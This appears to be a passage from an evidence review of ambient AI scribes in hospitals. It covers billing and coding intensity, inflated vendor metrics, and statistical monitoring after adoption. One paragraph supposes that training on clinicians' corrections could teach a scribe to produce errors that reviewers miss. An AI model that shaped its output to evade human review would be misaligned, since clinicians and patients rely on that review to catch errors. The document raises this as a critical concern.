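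The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the general claim that AI has raised coding intensity "unsubstantiated", without naming this study. The association attributes the rise to older and sicker patients, changes in coding rules, and simpler cases moving out of hospitals, which leaves the harder ones behind. These could plausibly explain a slow national increase, but not why one diagnosis would triple at some hospitals and barely change at others. The association also cites a 5% rise in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as evidence that patients are sicker. But hospitals' billing codes determine that index, so more intensive coding would raise it too.

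### What controlled studies found

The UCSF study by Holmgren and colleagues, which found 0.80 more visits a week among adopters, also measured billing, using 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians, of whom 698 adopted a scribe. Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week than they would have without one (interval 0.86 to 2.75), which UCSF reports as a 5.8% increase. At Medicare rates, that is $3,044 a year per physician, enough to pay for a cheaper licence but not the most expensive ones.

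Visits rose by 2.8%, so about half of the 5.8% increase comes from seeing more patients, which is additional care, and half from billing more per visit (1.058 / 1.028 = 1.029). Any of the first three explanations in the table could account for the higher billing per visit, and the researchers say they can't tell which. They estimate the increase per visit directly at 0.04 RVUs (0.02 to 0.07), or about $1.30, which adds up to $13 million over ten million visits.

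The estimate per visit may be too low because the model adjusts for things the scribe could change, including the length of the visit and a score based on illnesses in the patient's records from the previous year. If doctors use the time they save to talk to patients for longer and bill for it, adjusting for visit length removes part of that effect. If scribes lead doctors to record more illnesses, patients will look sicker at later visits, and the model will attribute some of the higher billing to their health instead of the scribe.

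Insurers didn't deny a larger share of adopters' claims, but that doesn't show the bills were accurate, because insurers process many claims without reading the notes and can pay a bill that is too high without realising it. The data also end in April 2025, before some insurers began to look more closely at high-level visits. An editorial published with the study therefore made too strong a claim when it concluded that scribes can increase revenue "without compromising billing integrity" (quoted in Becker's, *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*).

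Aslim and colleagues studied 1,868 physicians at a network of six hospitals that introduced Abridge's scribe in stages. Physicians who got access billed about 35 more units of work a month, compared with an increase of about 8 at UCSF. The paper reports this as a 21% increase over the previous average of 226.8 units, but 35 is 15% of 226.8.

The researchers attribute the increase to five or six more visits a month and a shift towards complex visits, with about three more a month at level 4 or 5. Those changes are too small to produce 35 units. Six more level 5 visits by established patients would add 17 units, and raising three other visits from level 3 to level 5 would add 4.5. The evidence for a shift towards complex visits is also weak, because three high-level visits out of five or six additional ones is an ordinary proportion. In the six systems that Trilliant Health studied, between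 53% and 73% of established patients' visits were at level 4 or 5 in 2024.

They also conclude that the high-level visits reflect care that physicians delivered "rather than an increase in coding intensity". But they suggest that physicians may have underbilled some visits before, and correcting that is an increase in coding intensity. Someone would have to check the new bills against the recordings to show that they are right.

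The Wisconsin trial team had professional coders check bills against the notes. Afshar and Baumann report on 6,110 notes, half of them written with the scribe, from all 66 participants. On a scale from 0 to 10, agreement between the note and the diagnoses on the bill averaged 6.87 with the scribe (interval 6.76 to 6.98) and 5.94 without it (5.81 to 6.07). This is some evidence that scribes don't lead clinicians to bill for diagnoses their notes don't support.

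The audit doesn't rule out over-billing, because the note and the bill still agree if the scribe adds a false diagnosis and the clinician bills for it. The audit also covered diagnosis codes but not the level of the visit, which sets the price of an office visit. It compared notes by whether the clinician had used the scribe, rather than by random assignment, so the result could be biased. For example, clinicians may have used the scribe for visits that were easier to code.

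### Insurers respond, and other people pay

In January 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute held a private workshop for leaders of health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies. The institute concluded in its report that AI is increasing billing intensity and medical spending. Insurers at the workshop said that coding intensity rose as soon as providers switched the tools on. Caroline Pearson, who runs the institute, told the Advisory Board (2026) that providers and investors also agreed in private that it was "quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity". Providers have little reason to say so if it isn't true, so their agreement is more persuasive than the insurers' complaints alone. But these are impressions rather than measurements, and providers who saw bills rise after buying a scribe could have mistaken a trend for an effect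 of the scribe.

Some insurers already pay less for high-level visits. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky report that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically lowering many claims at levels 4 and 5 by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. According to the Advisory Board, such a downgrade costs the provider about $50 on average. Insurers typically look for clinicians who bill more high-level visits than their peers, but a doctor with unusually sick patients will also stand out. The American Hospital Association complains that insurers downgrade claims without reading the notes and that providers must then file costly appeals. Several insurers have paused or dropped such policies after protests, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downgrading by AI.

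An insurer can also cut the rates it pays all practices, including those that never had a scribe. Suppose two practices each have 1,000 visits. One buys a scribe and bills 100 visits at level 4 instead of level 3, which brings in $50 more for each of those visits, or $5,000 in total. The insurer then recovers the money by paying both practices $2.50 less for every visit. The practice with the scribe is $2,500 better off, the other is $2,500 worse off, and total spending hasn't changed.

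A study that compared the two practices after the price cut would find a difference of $5,000, the same as if the insurer had done nothing. Half of that difference would be the other practice's loss. If the insurer raised premiums instead, the study would still find $5,000, and the employers and workers who paid the higher premiums wouldn't be in the data. Randomisation makes the two groups comparable, but comparing them still doesn't measure a cost that falls equally on both groups or on people outside the trial. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by measuring the levels that clinicians bill as well as the amounts that insurers pay, since a price cut changes only the amounts paid.

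Premiums can also rise before anyone has measured the effect, because insurers set them in advance. Digital Health Insights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) describes a forecast by the consulting firm PwC that the cost of treating people in employer plans will rise by 9% in 2027. PwC surveyed actuaries at 27 insurers, and nearly 70% of them put AI documentation and coding among their top three reasons for rising costs. However, PwC ranked the reasons by how far they departed from past trends, and labour, supplies and overall use of care still add more to the total.

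Insurers sometimes gain from fuller notes. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a fixed amount per member, and pays more for members with more serious diagnoses on record. If a scribe adds diagnoses, the insurer receives more taxpayer money, at least until the government adjusts its formula. Doctors gain only if they get a share of that revenue under their contract with the insurer. A study of the same scribe could therefore find that it costs insurers money in one programme and benefits them in another.

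To measure the effect on total spending, researchers would have to compare regions or insurance markets where scribes spread early with similar ones where they spread late, and count all spending by patients, employers, insurers and the government. The University of Minnesota's national study of Medicare claims comes closer to this than a study of a single hospital can. McDill reports that the team will compare claims from before and after health systems adopted scribes, including the diagnoses and services billed, the share of high-level visits, and spending per visit and in total. The team can't tell from claims alone whether the new codes are correct, so it could find that coding raised spending without knowing how much of the increase was over-billing.

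## Checking vendor and hospital figures against independent studies

A hospital choosing a scribe will usually see figures from vendors and other hospitals before it sees a controlled study. Most of those figures come from real data, but the people who publish them choose the unit, the sites and the comparison, which can make a saving of a few seconds per visit look very large.

### How to read a headline figure

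1. Find the denominator. In its 2025 report, the Peterson Health Technology Institute wrote that clinicians at the health system MultiCare reported "a 63% reduction in burnout". According to a table in the same report, 63% of clinicians who answered a survey reported less burnout, which is different, because each of them may have improved only slightly. Fierce Healthcare's *Early evaluation of AI scribes finds decreased burnout but limited financial ROI* repeated the first version.
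2. Find the comparison: similar clinicians without the tool, the same clinicians in an earlier period, or nothing at all.
3. Find out who counts as a user: everyone offered the tool, everyone who tried it, or only regular users.
4. Find out who chose the outcome, and whether they chose it before they saw the data.
5. Find out who paid for the analysis and who held the data.
6. Look for what the publisher left out, such as errors, licence fees, abandoned drafts and clinicians who gave up on the tool.
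7. Convert the figure to a unit that controlled studies also use, such as seconds per visit or dollars per clinician per year.

### How 15,791 hours becomes 22 seconds

The Permanente Medical Group, whose doctors treat Kaiser Permanente's patients in Northern California, published one of the best-known figures on scribes. Kaiser Permanente reports that 7,260 of its physicians used one in 2,576,627 patient encounters between October 2023 and December 2024. Feldheim (2025), in *AI scribes save 15,000 hours—and restore the human side of medicine*, gives the total saving as 15,791 hours. That makes

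15,791 × 3,600 / 2,576,627 ≈ 22 seconds per use.

The hours and encounters may not cover exactly the same period. The encounters cover 63 weeks, while the study describes the hours as saved "over one year of use". Becker's Hospital Review's *16K hours saved* gives 15 months for both. If the hours exclude the ten-week pilot, which had just over 300,000 encounters, the saving is 25 seconds per use, so the mismatch makes little difference.

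The saving averages about two minutes a week for each of the 7,260 physicians. However, Permanente Medicine's *AI scribes save physicians time, improve patient interactions and work satisfaction* reports that a third of the users accounted for 89% of the use. Even if that third saved all the hours, they gained only about six minutes a week each. The AMA's earlier article about the same programme was titled *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*, but at 22 seconds per use, a physician would need more than 160 visits a day to save an hour.

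Some published conversions are wrong. At eight hours a day, 15,791 hours is 1,974 working days, but the study gives 1,794, probably because someone swapped two digits. Permanente Medicine then described 1,794 working days as "nearly five years of work hours", which assumes a doctor works 365 days a year. Both mistakes understate the saving, so they seem careless rather than intended to exaggerate it.

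The UCLA estimate comparable to the 22 seconds is the 78 seconds that Nabla saved per scribed note, although its interval includes 22. The 23 seconds per note that Nabla saved at UCLA is closer to 22, but it is an average over all notes, scribed or not.

Permanente's analysis compared users with non-users, and the heaviest users had spent more time on notes to begin with, so some of the saving could be regression to the mean. The group also changed vendors after the pilot, so the total doesn't describe a single product. Feldheim writes that 84% of physicians reported better communication with patients but doesn't say how many answered; Kaiser Permanente reports 102 physician responses.

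### Revenue estimates from $2,004 to $54,000 a year

Vendors first pitched scribes as a way to give doctors time back. Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026) reports that vendors now also pitch them explicitly as a way to increase revenue. Suki, for example, advertises 5% more visits and $54,000 in additional revenue per user per year. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports that the five-site study found additional visits increased revenue by $167 a month.

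| Estimate | Per clinician per year | What it counts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suki | $54,000 | 5% more visits | The vendor's own |
| UCSF | $3,044 | More visits and higher billing per visit, at Medicare rates | Non-adopters |
| Five-site study ($167 a month) | $2,004 | More visits | Non-adopters |

The first two estimates are similar as percentages. If $54,000 is a 5% increase, each Suki user must already bring in about $1.08 million a year (54,000 / 0.05). UCSF's $3,044 is a 5.8% increase, which implies a base of only about $52,000 (3,044 / 0.058). Nearly all of the gap in dollars therefore comes from what counts as revenue. Suki's base is so large that it presumably includes revenue from sources such as procedures, tests and hospital charges. But 5% more visits would raise that revenue by 5% only if the additional patients needed as many tests and procedures as the existing ones.

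The two controlled estimates also differ in revenue per additional visit. In the five-site study, 0.49 additional visits a week brought in $167 a month, or about $79 each. At UCSF, about half of the $3,044 came from 0.80 additional visits a week, or about $35 each. UCSF's figure probably leaves out what Medicare pays towards a practice's costs. At the five-site study's rates, UCSF's gain would be roughly $6,900, still only an eighth of what Suki advertises.

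Licences cost from about $1,800 to $7,200 or more a year, based on monthly prices that ASPE collected. Suki doesn't publish its prices, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. AI Health Guide, an anonymous review site, lists Suki at $299 to $399 a month, or about $3,600 to $4,800 a year. The site is a weak source, but if its prices are roughly right, the added revenue would be more than ten times the cost of the licence on Suki's figure and less than the cost of the licence on the five-site estimate. To estimate its own profit, a hospital should apply the percentage increase from a controlled study to its revenue from office visits, then subtract the cost of the licence and of the staff and rooms for the additional visits.

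### One pilot with two sets of results

Suki also promotes KLAS's *Suki ROI Validations 2026* (2026), a report on three Suki customers by a firm that rates health software. Suki's *New KLAS report* calls it independent. KLAS carried out the interviews, but Suki asked it to include better coding, more visits and patient satisfaction among the outcomes. The reported monthly revenue gains per clinician were $862 at FMOL Health, $2,629 at McLeod Health and $178 at Rush University System for Health.

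AI Health Guide quotes a gain of $1,223 a month from the KLAS study. This figure is the simple average of the gains at three health systems, where KLAS measured 91 clinicians at FMOL, 32 at McLeod and 186 at Rush. The average weighted by number of clinicians is $633. The simple average is almost twice as high because it gives McLeod, with a tenth of the clinicians, the same weight as Rush.

Suki's *When AI Actually Pays Off* says KLAS measured "the population", not the enthusiasts. But at FMOL and McLeod, the analysis included only clinicians who used Suki for more than 20% of their visits, and Rush looked at clinicians who were already using Suki. FMOL credited its results partly to a "coalition of the willing".

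McLeod's staff also published their own account of the pilot, *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, Collier and colleagues). The two accounts give the same total but differ on what produced it.

| McLeod pilot | KLAS | Frost and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians analysed | 32 | 23 |
| Increase in visits | 18.3% | 8.5% (established patients) |
| Monthly gain from coding | $1,004 | $379 |
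| Total monthly gain | $2,629 | $2,629 |
| Response rate to the clinician survey | 56% | 36.7% |

KLAS used a different sample and included new patients in its coding analysis, which may explain some of the differences. The response rates probably come from the same 18 replies, since 18 is 36.7% of the 49 clinicians who joined the pilot and 56% of the 32 KLAS counted.

Fierce Healthcare's *Rush, McLeod Health and FMOL Health report revenue gains* describes the $1,004 as the gain after subscription costs and reports that it has since grown to $2,629. Frost and colleagues, however, report that McLeod paid no usage fees during the pilot, and they project the $2,629 from the pilot itself. The apparent growth may therefore only reflect two ways of calculating the gain.

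The paper is more useful than the KLAS report because it reports the pilot's weaknesses. The pilot had no control group, so the researchers couldn't rule out seasonal effects. All but $379 of the projected gain came from seeing more patients, which a busy season could also produce. McLeod had also limited the pilot to physicians in the top 30% for documentation efficiency.

### What Nabla left out of its press release

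Nabla's press release on the UCLA trial (Nabla, 2025) concerns a much better study. The release reported the main result correctly but left out much of the abstract of the trial's paper, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*.

| | Trial abstract | Nabla's press release |
|---|---|---|
| Time in notes with Nabla | 9.5% less than control (interval 1.8% to 17.2%) | 9.5% less than control, no interval |
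| Time in notes with DAX | 1.7% less, not significant | The same |
| Share of visits with Nabla | 29.5% | Left out |
| Burnout and workload | Potential improvements that need confirmation in larger trials | Potential improvements |
| Accuracy and safety | "Occasional" clinically significant inaccuracies; one mild adverse event | Left out |
| The two products | Clinicians reported similar performance | Left out |
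| Number of visits | 48,349 in the two scribe groups | More than 48,000 in all three groups |
| Funding | UCLA's Department of Medicine and others | Left out |

Nabla understated the number of visits in the trial, which UCLA Health puts at about 72,000 across all three groups. Leaving out the rate of use may also have hurt the company, because a 9.5% saving is more impressive when physicians used the scribe in fewer than a third of their visits.

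The missing information about accuracy is more serious. Physicians rated how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies at 2.8 out of five for Nabla and 2.7 for DAX. A hospital that read only the press release would learn about the time saving but not the errors its doctors would have to catch. Nabla also emphasised that it was the only product with a significant improvement in the primary outcome. This is true, but the direct comparison with DAX was borderline, so the claim makes the evidence that Nabla is better sound stronger than it is.

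Still, Nabla's press release is fairly good. It reports the result against a control group, even though the before-and-after figure of 15% would have looked better, and it keeps the word "potential" when describing the survey results.

### A score that rises when clinicians check less

Some vendors define their own metrics. Kang and Zhang (2026), in *KnowBench*, propose one called "effort reduction" for the scribe made by their company, Knowtex. If *g* is the AI draft and *R* is the part of it that remains in the signed note, then

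effort reduction = length of *R* / length of *g*.

Knowtex reports a score of 97.99% across more than a million signed notes in 13 specialties. If clinicians also counted formatting changes, but nothing else, as edits, the score would still be at least 95.7%.

The score depends on how many words need correcting and on how many of those the clinician corrects. If clinicians change only words that are wrong, then

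effort reduction = 1 − (share of words that are wrong × share of those corrected).

| Illustrative case | Words wrong in the draft | Share of those corrected | Effort reduction | Wrong words left, as a share of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 5% | 80% | 96% | 1% |
| Hurried review | 5% | 40% | 98% | 3% |
| Worse software, hurried review | 8% | 25% | 98% | 6% |

A clinician who signs every draft without reading it would give any scribe a perfect effort-reduction score. Omissions also don't lower the score, because the formula doesn't count text that clinicians add. If a doctor deletes eight words from a 400-word draft and types 200 words that the scribe left out, effort reduction is still 98%, even though the doctor wrote about a third of the final note.

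Kang and Zhang acknowledge most of this. They write that accepted text isn't necessarily correct, and they recommend measuring review time as well, because a high score with almost no review time suggests that clinicians are approving drafts without checking them. They also list six things that anyone publishing such a score should disclose, but they withhold several of them for their own product: the share of drafts that clinicians signed, how much of the final note the scribe wrote, and how the score varied between visits. They don't report review times either. The 97.99% score also includes text that the software carried forward from earlier notes, which clinicians may keep without reading.

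Knowtex also uses clinicians' corrections to train its models. This could make the drafts more accurate, but it could also train the models to write errors that clinicians don't notice, since either change would reduce the number of corrections.

Similar metrics from other companies aren't comparable with this one. Abridge advertises that 81% of notes at Corewell Health "required no editing", but that figure counts notes rather than words. A 98% reduction in effort could mean that clinicians changed 2% of every note, so that none went unedited, or that they deleted 2% of the drafts and didn't edit the rest.

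### Why expectations are too high

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) compares what people expected from AI tools with what later studies measured. Microsoft publicised an average saving of five minutes per encounter for DAX Copilot. In the UCLA trial, DAX users saved five seconds per note relative to the control group, according to EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study*, and that difference could be due to chance. Physicians without a scribe spent only about four minutes on a note, which is less than the saving Microsoft publicised, so Microsoft's figure must include other work or describe much slower writers.

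The same paper reviews two other fields. In a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, 16 experienced software developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is better evidence about people's forecasts than about what coding tools can do now. In hospitals, Epic had reported that its sepsis prediction model scored 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, but an outside test found a score of 0.63.

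Lobentanzer gives three main reasons for such gaps. People use the tools less than planned, checking the output takes time, and the advertised measure often differs from the one researchers use later. Low use and differing measures are clearly problems with scribes. For example of low use, about 15% of the UCLA physicians assigned a scribe never used it. The evidence on checking time is weaker, because the UCLA trial didn't separate it from the rest of the time in notes.

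The paper uses striking examples instead of a systematic sample of vendors' claims, so it can't show how large the typical gap is. It also includes a trial of GitHub Copilot on a simple programming task in which developers underestimated the benefit, estimating a gain of about 35% when they had finished 56% faster. Its practical advice is still sound. Before buying a tool, a hospital should write down the benefit it expects, subtract the time needed to check the tool's output, and later measure the result in the same unit.

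### Vendors and hospitals both have an interest

Vendors have data that outside researchers usually lack, including drafts, edits, software versions and use across many hospitals. Knowtex has a million notes, far more than any trial has covered, which could reveal problems too rare for a trial to detect. Vendors' data can also be accurate. One of McLeod's researchers checked the vendor's figures against the hospital's records and found no discrepancies.

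Some vendors also help produce unfavourable results. Suki employees took part in the study by Palm and colleagues that found hallucinations in more of the AI notes than of the specialists' notes. One product manager told the Peterson Health Technology Institute that the company gets "love letters" from clinicians but still finds the return on investment very difficult to quantify.

Hospitals that have chosen a product have an interest too, since their executives need to justify the purchase. The medical group's chief technology officer co-wrote the Permanente analysis. At McLeod, Frost led the selection as chief medical informatics officer and was the paper's first author. In the hospital's blinded comparison of notes, another vendor scored higher than the one McLeod chose, with 45.2% of the points against 34.9%. The hospital preferred the chosen product's other functions and how it worked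 within Epic, and cancelled a planned side-by-side trial. The choice may have been reasonable, but without that trial nobody knows whether the other product would have done better in the clinic.

### What vendors should disclose

An interest in the result is a reason to ask for more detail, not to ignore the figure. A buyer could use a vendor's figure with much more confidence if the vendor published:

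- the number of clinicians who were offered the scribe, tried it, used it regularly and stopped, with results for all of them;
- results for a comparison group over the same months, with confidence intervals;
- the exact definition of each outcome, and the date when someone fixed it;
- the software version and the dates of use;
- the number of drafts that clinicians discarded, the text they added and the time they spent reviewing;
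- who paid, who analysed the data, and whether the vendor could block publication;
- results from every site that ran a pilot, including those that didn't buy the product.

Without the last item, even accurate figures can mislead. Suppose a product has no effect on revenue, but the measured change varies by chance between hospitals, with a standard deviation of $500 per clinician per month. If a vendor runs pilots at 50 hospitals and publishes the three best results, those will show an average gain of about $950 per clinician per month. An outside firm could check every number from those three hospitals and find no errors.

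## Monitoring after adoption

Even a hospital that runs its own careful trial can't rely on the result for long. Vendors update their scribes without notice, clinicians change how they use them, and hospitals extend them to new kinds of work. Savings in one department are only a rough guide to savings in another. Nation.Cymru's *AI cuts time spent writing clinic letters by 70%* (2026) describes a small trial in Cardiff where staff spent 70% less time writing clinic letters with a scribe, but critical care clinicians spent 54% less time on discharge letters.

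The documentation methods that ambient scribes replace also change over time. Before the Wisconsin trial, 12 of the 66 participants worked with scribes. Afshar and Baumann report that UW Health has since cut the number of clinicians using virtual scribes from 250 to 35, so the "usual practice" in the trial's control group has partly disappeared.

### Wisconsin's monitoring scheme

The Wisconsin team designed a scheme to detect such changes and piloted it before the trial, from June to October 2024, with 20 clinicians and 8,527 visits. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* describes the steps:

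1. A dashboard combines data from the EHR and the scribe. Analysts track time in notes, after-hours work and utilisation, the share of eligible notes written with the scribe. Hospital staff chose these measures as the most sensitive to workflow problems.
2. Every two weeks, analysts take the latest month of data and compare its first two weeks with its last two.
3. They subtract the change among clinicians who have enrolled but don't have the scribe yet, which gives a difference-in-differences estimate of the drift.
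4. A statistical test flags any drift that is too large to put down to chance.
5. A flag triggers a search for the cause and a discussion with the managers who run the service.

These tests didn't detect the most serious problem in the pilot, a drop in the accuracy of diagnosis coding. Before clinicians used the scribe, their standard note template automatically listed the diagnoses they had entered during the visit, which reminded them to document the evidence for each one. Staff removed the list to simplify the template. Professional coders later reviewed 797 visits and found that accuracy had fallen from 79% to 35%. Some diagnoses appeared only in the note or only on the visit's diagnosis list, and some codes were too vague. The team put an automatically updated list back into the template and gave clinicians more training, and accuracy rose to 80%.

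In the four-week window around the template change, time in notes rose by 26 minutes a day relative to the comparison group, but the interval ranged from a 3-minute fall to a 55-minute rise. The changes in utilisation and after-hours work were also compatible with no effect. More data might not have revealed the problem, because none of the three measures shows whether the codes match the note. The scribe didn't cause the problem, so a vendor that monitored only its own software could also have missed it.

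The coders spent 598 hours on these reviews, too many to sustain during the trial. The team therefore built an automated reviewer with GPT-4o and tested it on the ten most common diagnoses. Judged against the coders' work, an average of 88% of the codes it assigned were correct, but it found only 66% of the codes it should have. Its overall scores tracked the coders' closely (correlation 0.97). It could probably detect another collapse in accuracy, but it misses too many codes to show that an individual note is correct.

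### Setting thresholds

Testing three measures every two weeks means 78 tests a year. At the usual 5% threshold, a hospital should expect about four false alarms a year even if nothing changes. If each takes 20 staff hours to investigate, the total is about 78 hours a year. Testing ten specialties separately would raise the total to about 780 hours, and staff who keep finding nothing may start to ignore the alarms.

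Wisconsin used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. The pilot had 13 windows and three measures, so if the correction covered all 39 tests, each had a threshold of 0.13%. That prevents nearly all false alarms, but it also hides real problems. The interval for time in notes implies a standard error of about 14.7 minutes. For an 80% chance of detection, a change would have to be at least

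(3.22 + 0.84) × 14.7 ≈ 60 minutes a day,

where 3.22 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the chance of detection. The scribe saved about 21 minutes a day in the later trial, so it could have lost its entire benefit without the test reliably noticing. Even at an uncorrected 5% threshold, the figure is 41 minutes. Detecting a 21-minute loss at the stricter threshold would take roughly eight times as many clinicians, or about 160.

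Rolling windows also miss slow changes. If daily time spent on notes rises by one minute every two weeks, each comparison finds an increase of only about a minute, but after a year the daily total has risen by 26 minutes. A sudden change also stops showing up once both halves of the window come after it. Hospitals should also compare each month with a fixed baseline, such as the same month in the year before adoption.

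Using two thresholds can limit the time spent on false alarms. A drift that passes the lower threshold prompts an hour's work to look for a software update, a new template or a staff shortage, and to check whether the drift persists over the next two weeks. A full investigation follows only if the drift passes the higher threshold or remains unexplained. A wrong dose that reaches a patient should trigger a full investigation immediately, without any statistical test.

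A utilisation threshold that suits a group may not suit individuals. Wisconsin set its minimum acceptable utilisation at 48%, three standard deviations below the mean, and used it to help decide who should have a licence. But a quarter of the clinicians in the pilot averaged 50.6% or less, so applying the 48% threshold strictly to individuals could flag many clinicians whose use had not changed.

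### Keeping a comparison group

Once everyone has the scribe, Wisconsin's scheme can only track changes among users, so a busy flu season can look like a fault in the software. Comparing visits with and without the scribe doesn't solve this, because clinicians choose which visits to record, as in the Stanford study by Preiksaitis and colleagues.

A hospital can keep a fair comparison by holding back a random group. Clinicians who already rely on the scribe won't want to lose it, but a hospital could give it to randomly chosen new staff on arrival and to the rest three months later. This measures the effect of the current version, though only for newcomers. The held-back group can also be small. If *h* is the share held back, the width of the confidence interval is proportional to

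1 / √(*h*(1 − *h*)).

Holding back 10% makes the interval about two thirds wider than holding back half, but it inconveniences a fifth as many people.

Hospitals can also stagger updates by giving each new version to a randomly chosen half of their clinics four weeks before the rest, so nobody has to give up a scribe. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for evaluating AI in heart imaging, notes that randomising whole facilities can reduce contamination, where one group picks up the other's habits. Hospitals shouldn't keep switching clinics between versions, because habits from one version can carry over to the next, as they can in a crossover trial.

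Staggering measures only how each version differs from the last. Adding up the differences shows how much the product's effect has changed since the original trial, but the errors accumulate too. If a hospital estimates the effects of five updates to within 5 minutes each, it knows the total only to within about 11 minutes (5 × √5), assuming the errors are independent, so an occasional comparison group without any scribe is still useful.

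The vendor has to run two versions at once and tell the hospital when it changes either of them. In *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, Biro, Pines and colleagues (2026) write that health care organisations struggle to get meaningful performance information from vendors. One of them works for the vendor Suki. Hospitals have most leverage before they sign, so the contract should require version numbers and advance notice of changes. It should also exempt urgent safety fixes from the staggered rollout.

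### Incidents, complaints and consent

Some dangerous errors take only seconds to correct, so they barely affect the time clinicians spend in notes. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a scribe used by Dutch cardiologists turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch word for plant care. In another draft, it added advice to continue chemotherapy after a patient had described a history of cancer. Clinicians' reports would reveal these errors, which logs would miss.

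| Source | What it can catch | Why the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff incident reports | Errors that affected care, and near misses | Staff report only what they notice and link to the scribe |
| Patient complaints | A wrong history in the signed note; recording without permission | Many patients never read their notes or complain |
| Consent records | Clinics where many patients refuse or nobody asks | Refusals may go unrecorded |
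| Audits of random notes | Errors that nobody noticed | Small samples miss rare errors |

Evaluators have tracked some of these for years. *The impact of nuance DAX ambient listening AI documentation* (2024), a study of clinics in 2022, included reported safety events and patient opt-outs among its main outcomes.

Refusal rates vary widely. In the Wisconsin trial, 22 patients (0.08%) declined. In an evaluation at nine London sites, 92% of patients consented, according to HTN's *GOSH shares study into AI scribe pilot across nine London NHS sites*. At London's rate, about 2,200 patients would have declined in Wisconsin. The patients and the explanations they heard may have differed, but some refusals in Wisconsin may also be missing from the data, because a clinician can leave the scribe off when a patient hesitates. A consent rate close to 100% is therefore a reason to check how clinicians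 ask for consent.

Written records of consent can also be misleading. The Wisconsin team found gaps in how clinicians obtained consent, and it updated their training. Its revised template also automatically added information about the patient's consent to the note. This text is useful if it comes from a record of the patient's answer, but if it appears by default, it will be in the note even when nobody asked. A false statement of consent could weaken the hospital's position in a privacy dispute. Hospitals can check these statements by asking a random sample of patients whether anyone requested their permission.

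Protecting privacy can make errors harder to investigate. Great Ormond Street Hospital tells patients in its *Ambient voice technology AI scribe FAQs* that its vendor, TORTUS, holds no patient data and doesn't use any to train its AI. This reduces the risk of a leak, but the hospital must then store any recordings it needs for checking notes. A reasonable compromise is to keep recordings from a random sample of consenting patients for a few weeks.

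### Turning individual reports into evidence

One complaint rarely shows whether a product has a general fault. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a system in which people affected by a particular AI product report specific bad experiences, and an administrator combines the reports over time to look for patterns. Certain patterns trigger action. The administrator can be the vendor, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator.

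In their scribe example, a hospital collects clinicians' comments along with the draft note and any edits to it, much as UCSF did. If the reports show that the scribe often makes mistakes with drugs taken on a schedule, the hospital tells the vendor and warns its clinicians. Incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different AI systems, so they seldom reveal a pattern in one product. The example relies on health workers, but hospitals should also accept reports from patients, who may spot errors in the signed note that the clinician missed.

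The main weakness is that reports have no denominator. The number of reports is

reports = scribed visits × errors per visit × share noticed × share of those reported.

Suppose a hospital gets 20 error reports from 10,000 scribed visits in January and 40 from 25,000 in June. The number of reports has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 2.0 to 1.6 per 1,000 visits. The hospital can calculate this rate because it knows how often clinicians use the scribe, which an outside body often doesn't know. Even the hospital can't tell from the rate whether the drafts improved or clinicians became less likely to notice or report errors.

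Dai and colleagues point to the US reporting system for vaccines, where investigators look for side effects that people report more often than a baseline rate would predict, such as myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination. Scribes have no comparable baseline for most errors, but a hospital can compare the mix of reports instead. Suppose 10 of 100 reports concerned doses before an update and 12 of 60 did afterwards. The ratio of dose reports to other reports rose from 0.11 to 0.25, even though the total number of reports fell. That is a good reason to audit doses, as long as clinicians didn't become more willing to report dose errors in particular. To estimate the error rate itself, the hospital needs to ask clinicians about randomly chosen drafts instead of waiting for comments.

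Pooling reports across hospitals would help most with rare harm. UW Health's clinicians have produced 208,447 notes with the scribe. At the earlier illustrative rate of 65 harmful errors per million visits, about 14 of those notes would have led to harm. If staff reported a tenth of these cases, the hospital would have about one report. A hospital can't see a pattern in a single report, but fifty hospitals of the same size would have about 70 between them. Dai and colleagues knew of no public system for pooling such reports about AI that was in mainstream use.

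### Evidence from hospital rollouts

Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026) summarises a September 2026 study that followed staff from several professions at multiple hospital sites before and after they got a scribe. The study measured documentation time, note quality, and the experience of clinicians and patients, a wider range than most log studies cover. It concluded that the scribe reduced the burden of documentation, though the before-and-after design means this result needs the usual caution.

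The London evaluation, led by Great Ormond Street Hospital, covered more than 17,000 patient encounters in hospitals, GP practices, mental health services and ambulance teams. HTN's *GOSH goes live with AI scribe in outpatient services* reports that appointments became 8.2% shorter and that clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients. If a 20-minute appointment used to include 10 minutes of interaction, it would now last 18.4 minutes and include 12.4 minutes of interaction. The time for everything else would have to fall from 10 minutes to 6. That 4-minute saving is much larger than the one observers measured in Dutch general practice, where documentation time fell by 43 seconds per consultation.

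Those averages may hide large differences between an ambulance and a psychiatric clinic, so each service should monitor its own results. The project also took two years, long enough for the software to change a good deal. TORTUS calls the evaluation independent but also says the company "co-ran" it. The hospital has since introduced the scribe across its outpatient services, where it can check whether the gains last.

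### Who is responsible for monitoring

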